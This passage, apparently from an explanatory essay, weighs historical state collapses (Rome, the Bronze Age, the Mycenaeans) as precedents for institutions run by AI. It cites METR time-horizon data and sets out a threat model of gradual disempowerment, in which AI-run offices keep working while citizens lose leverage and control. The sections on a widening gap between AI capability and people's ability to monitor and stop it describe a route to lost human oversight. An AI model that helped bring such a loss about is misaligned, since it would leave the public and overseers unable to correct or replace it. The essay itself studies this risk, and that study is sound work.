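About 5 percent of the crises that Hoyer's team studied ended in some kind of collapse, but that figure is a weak basis for estimating the chance that a country in a crisis over AI would collapse. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past rates because they have records of millions of similar houses. The 168 crises in the later analysis range from early Rome to the United States of the 1930s, and none of them involved AI. The rate also depends on which crises are included. Of Turchin's hundred or so crises, 60 percent ended in the death of the state, partly because he counted different things.

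A mechanism can carry over from a single case if researchers understand it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out two conditions from the philosopher Paul Bartha. In the known case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the feature being predicted. The two cases must also not differ in a way that would break this connection in the new case.

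Oil states meet the first condition reasonably well, because rulers have less reason to give taxpayers a say when revenue comes from other sources. A country whose AI suppliers were all foreign and untaxed would not meet the second condition.

Counting similarities cannot replace this kind of reasoning. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. A list of things the United States shares with Rome, such as a large army and rich senators, is weak evidence in the same way unless someone shows how those things brought Rome down.

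A difference between two cases can even strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars could support life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it less like Antarctica but makes ancient life there more likely, because cold hinders life. Similarly, a state with AI guards instead of human ones would be less like an oil state, but its people would have even less leverage over their rulers.

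Archaeologists have argued for decades about when comparisons between past and present societies are sound. Some use the art of today's San people in southern Africa to interpret ancient rock paintings, both those made by the San's ancestors and those in Europe. The philosopher Adrian Currie asks whether cultural traits stay stable over time and whether similar environments produce similar cultures. He also stresses combining analogies with other evidence. For AI, that means checking any mechanism drawn from past collapses against present-day records, such as those on hiring and court backlogs.

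### The choice of cases

Historians write more about disasters than about crises that passed, which makes collapse look more common than it is. Suppose 100 societies go through a severe crisis and 10 collapse. If historians study 9 of those 10 but only 15 of the 90 that survived, then 9 of the 24 crises in their books end in collapse, which is about 38 percent and nearly four times the real rate.

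Studying mainly failures also distorts claims about causes. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly to pressure from foreign rivals. The political scientist Barbara Geddes tested this claim on Latin America in 1990 and found that most countries that had suffered serious military defeats had no revolution afterwards, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without such a defeat. Heavy taxes likewise explain little about Rome's collapse unless states with lighter taxes tended to survive.

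States with many clerks left the most records, so historians know most about governments that were unusually good at administration. Short-lived states may be missing from the record, which is one reason researchers can't agree on whether states become more likely to collapse as they get older.

The bias that matters most for AI is that historians tend to notice collapses that left obvious traces, such as burnt cities or gaps in the list of kings. An office that ran well but stopped answering to the public would leave full archives and no ruins, so researchers looking for collapses would have no reason to study it. The literature on collapse therefore can't show how often institutions have kept working while people lost control of them.

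### More output instead of less

Past collapses reduced output and complexity, while AI may increase both. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* summarises Tainter's theory as holding that a society falls to a simpler level, at which extra complexity is worthwhile again. A society that AI kept making richer would not have this reason to fall.

Societies usually become more complex before they collapse. Rome had more soldiers and officials in the fourth century than at its height. Growth can also hide a loss of capability, which *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls capability masking. An organisation that replaces staff with AI sees the savings immediately, but notices only later that it has lost the people who could have maintained its systems.

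While it lasts, higher output from AI makes a breakdown less likely, because a richer state can absorb larger shocks. But it could also make a loss of public control more likely. Roman peasants could weaken their government by abandoning their fields, whereas a government funded by AI profits would lose little revenue if its citizens left.

### Months instead of decades

Rome's army and bureaucracy grew over centuries, while AI's abilities change within months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this change with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. Most of the tasks involve software.

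In March 2025 the best AI models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour. By November 2026 they could complete tasks that take about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this measure, called the time horizon, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would be regulating models with about a hundred times the time horizon of those it first debated.

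The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

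Everyday work is also messier than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

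Faisal also describes a test in which METR had models design evaluations for its own research. METR could not use any of the evaluations, though the best model had reached "borderline above the bar" and a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Much of a benefits officer's work is closer to that kind of judgement than to a coding test, so AI may be less ready for public offices than the time horizons suggest.

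The difference in speed between AI and past causes of collapse is easy to exaggerate. Institutions adopt AI much more slowly than it improves, and some past failures were quick. The Ayyubids, for example, lost power in Egypt about six months after a sultan's death. Even so, rapid AI progress probably makes institutions more likely to lose capacity, because laws, training and court rulings lag behind what AI suppliers can offer.

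*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as a gap between what AI can do and society's ability to understand, monitor and stop it. The gap can widen without danger if existing safeguards have enough margin. People may also notice a fast change sooner than a slow one and resist while they still have leverage. How long past declines took is therefore a poor guide to how much time people have.

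### Institutions that could run without people

People did the work of all past institutions, and when a state fell, some of them survived and could help to rebuild. The Germanic kings who replaced Rome's government in the West could still employ people who knew Latin and Roman law. If AI did all the work of a ministry for a generation, there might be nobody left who had ever done it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that cutting junior posts stops expertise from passing to new staff.

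*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) models a whole society in which people rely on AI and stop making the effort that used to produce shared knowledge, leaving both people and AI with less to draw on. The result depends on how much people cut back their effort when AI helps them, which the paper does not measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. The paper concludes that such a collapse is largely a matter of choice, because societies can invest in institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

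Skills held by people can also be lost. After the Mycenaean palaces of Greece fell around 1200 BCE, Greeks seem to have stopped writing for about four centuries, because hardly anyone outside the palaces had used the script. AI could make recovery easier, because anyone with a copy of the model and the tax records could restart a tax office soon after a disaster if they had electricity and suitable computers.

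AI therefore makes a permanent loss of capacity less likely but a permanent loss of control more likely. Citizens can't regain control of an institution by refusing to work for it if it doesn't need their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone doesn't cause a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Past recoveries are weak evidence of whether people would keep either, since every rebuilt state needed people again.

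### Fewer neighbours to fall back on

Past societies mostly fell one at a time. Farmers who left the Four Corners region could join other Pueblo communities, and a strong neighbour could take over a failed state. Today nearly all usable land belongs to some state, and countries share suppliers, banks and software.

The Late Bronze Age is the best historical counterexample. Around 1200 BCE the Hittite Empire, the Mycenaean palaces and the city of Ugarit, which were linked by trade, all fell within a few decades. Egypt survived, but with less power. Links between societies can also save one of them, because its neighbours can send food or staff. A breakdown might also cut the links that spread it, as in a scenario that *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* cites, in which wars and famines reverse much of globalisation.

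AI adds the risk that many institutions will depend on the same model. Suppose that ten offices each face a 5 percent chance that their AI system will fail in a given year. If they use separate systems that fail independently, the chance that at least one office loses its AI is 40 percent, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. If they share one system, the chance that any office loses its AI falls to 5 percent, but all ten would lose it at the same time and none could help the others.

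Sharing a system therefore makes failures rarer but a widespread loss of capacity more likely. Tighter links have a less clear effect on public control, because they spread both the pressure to automate and news of successful resistance. The lack of unused land matters less than it seems, since few people today could live by farming it. The lack mainly makes past escapes from collapse less useful as evidence about the present.

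### A cause that people can switch off

Companies design AI models and can change or withdraw them, whereas no government could stop a drought. Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Unlike drought, AI is made by people, but so were the causes in the main theories of collapse, such as Rome's bureaucracy and China's examinations. Roman emperors could in principle have dismissed soldiers, and Qing emperors could have created more official posts, but the cost, danger from rivals, or people who would have lost from the change held them back.

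Early choices also become hard to reverse. British railway companies built lines with different distances between the rails until Parliament set a standard for new lines in 1846. The Great Western Railway did not convert the last of its wider track until 1892. Jedlička cites the dispute over track widths as an example of path dependence, in which past decisions limit later ones. Replacing an AI system in thousands of offices could be harder than converting track if the staff who had worked without it were gone.

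Because people can change AI, institutions are less likely to lose capacity, provided that someone wants to prevent the loss and acts early. But company directors and ministers decide whether to shut AI off, and some of them might benefit from an institution that ignored the public.

### Industrialisation, printing and bureaucracy

Writers who doubt that Rome is a good precedent often choose another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws lessons from the Industrial Revolution. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI has more in common with writing and printing, because it extends people's mental abilities more than their physical ones.

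Industrialisation is a precedent for a painful transition that ended well. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then caught up, and many working men gained the vote. But factories needed workers, who could strike. If AI did both the old jobs and the new ones, there would be little reason to expect wages to catch up in the same way.

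The history of printing suggests that, under AI, established authorities will lose their hold on information and conflict will follow. A press could produce about 3,600 pages a day, compared with 40 for a skilled copyist, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026). Printing ended the scarcity of copies, much as AI is ending the scarcity of well-written complaints and lawsuits. Jedlička links printing to the spread of the Reformation and, more loosely, to the Thirty Years' War.

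If AI followed the precedent of printing, it would weaken institutions but give outsiders more power, which is nearly the opposite of gradual disempowerment. The comparison is weak because people wrote what the presses printed, whereas AI can write the text itself, and a few companies control the most capable models. Printing is also a poor guide to how fast AI might spread. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* notes that printing took more than a century to spread because printers needed presses, a supply of paper and a publishing trade. AI can reach most offices through computers they already have.

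The growth of bureaucracy is probably the most useful of these precedents for understanding courts and tax offices. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a fully developed bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy and will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army, for instance, only needs to replace the top officials. This suggests that institutions will keep their capacity and people will compete to control them.

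The public can win that competition. Britain opened most of its civil service to competitive examination in 1870, between two Reform Acts that gave more men the vote, and elected governments went on to control a much larger state. But the officials were people who could testify to Parliament, refuse an unlawful order or resign in protest. To keep the same degree of control if AI replaced them, elected governments would need laws requiring AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and keep records that Parliament could inspect.
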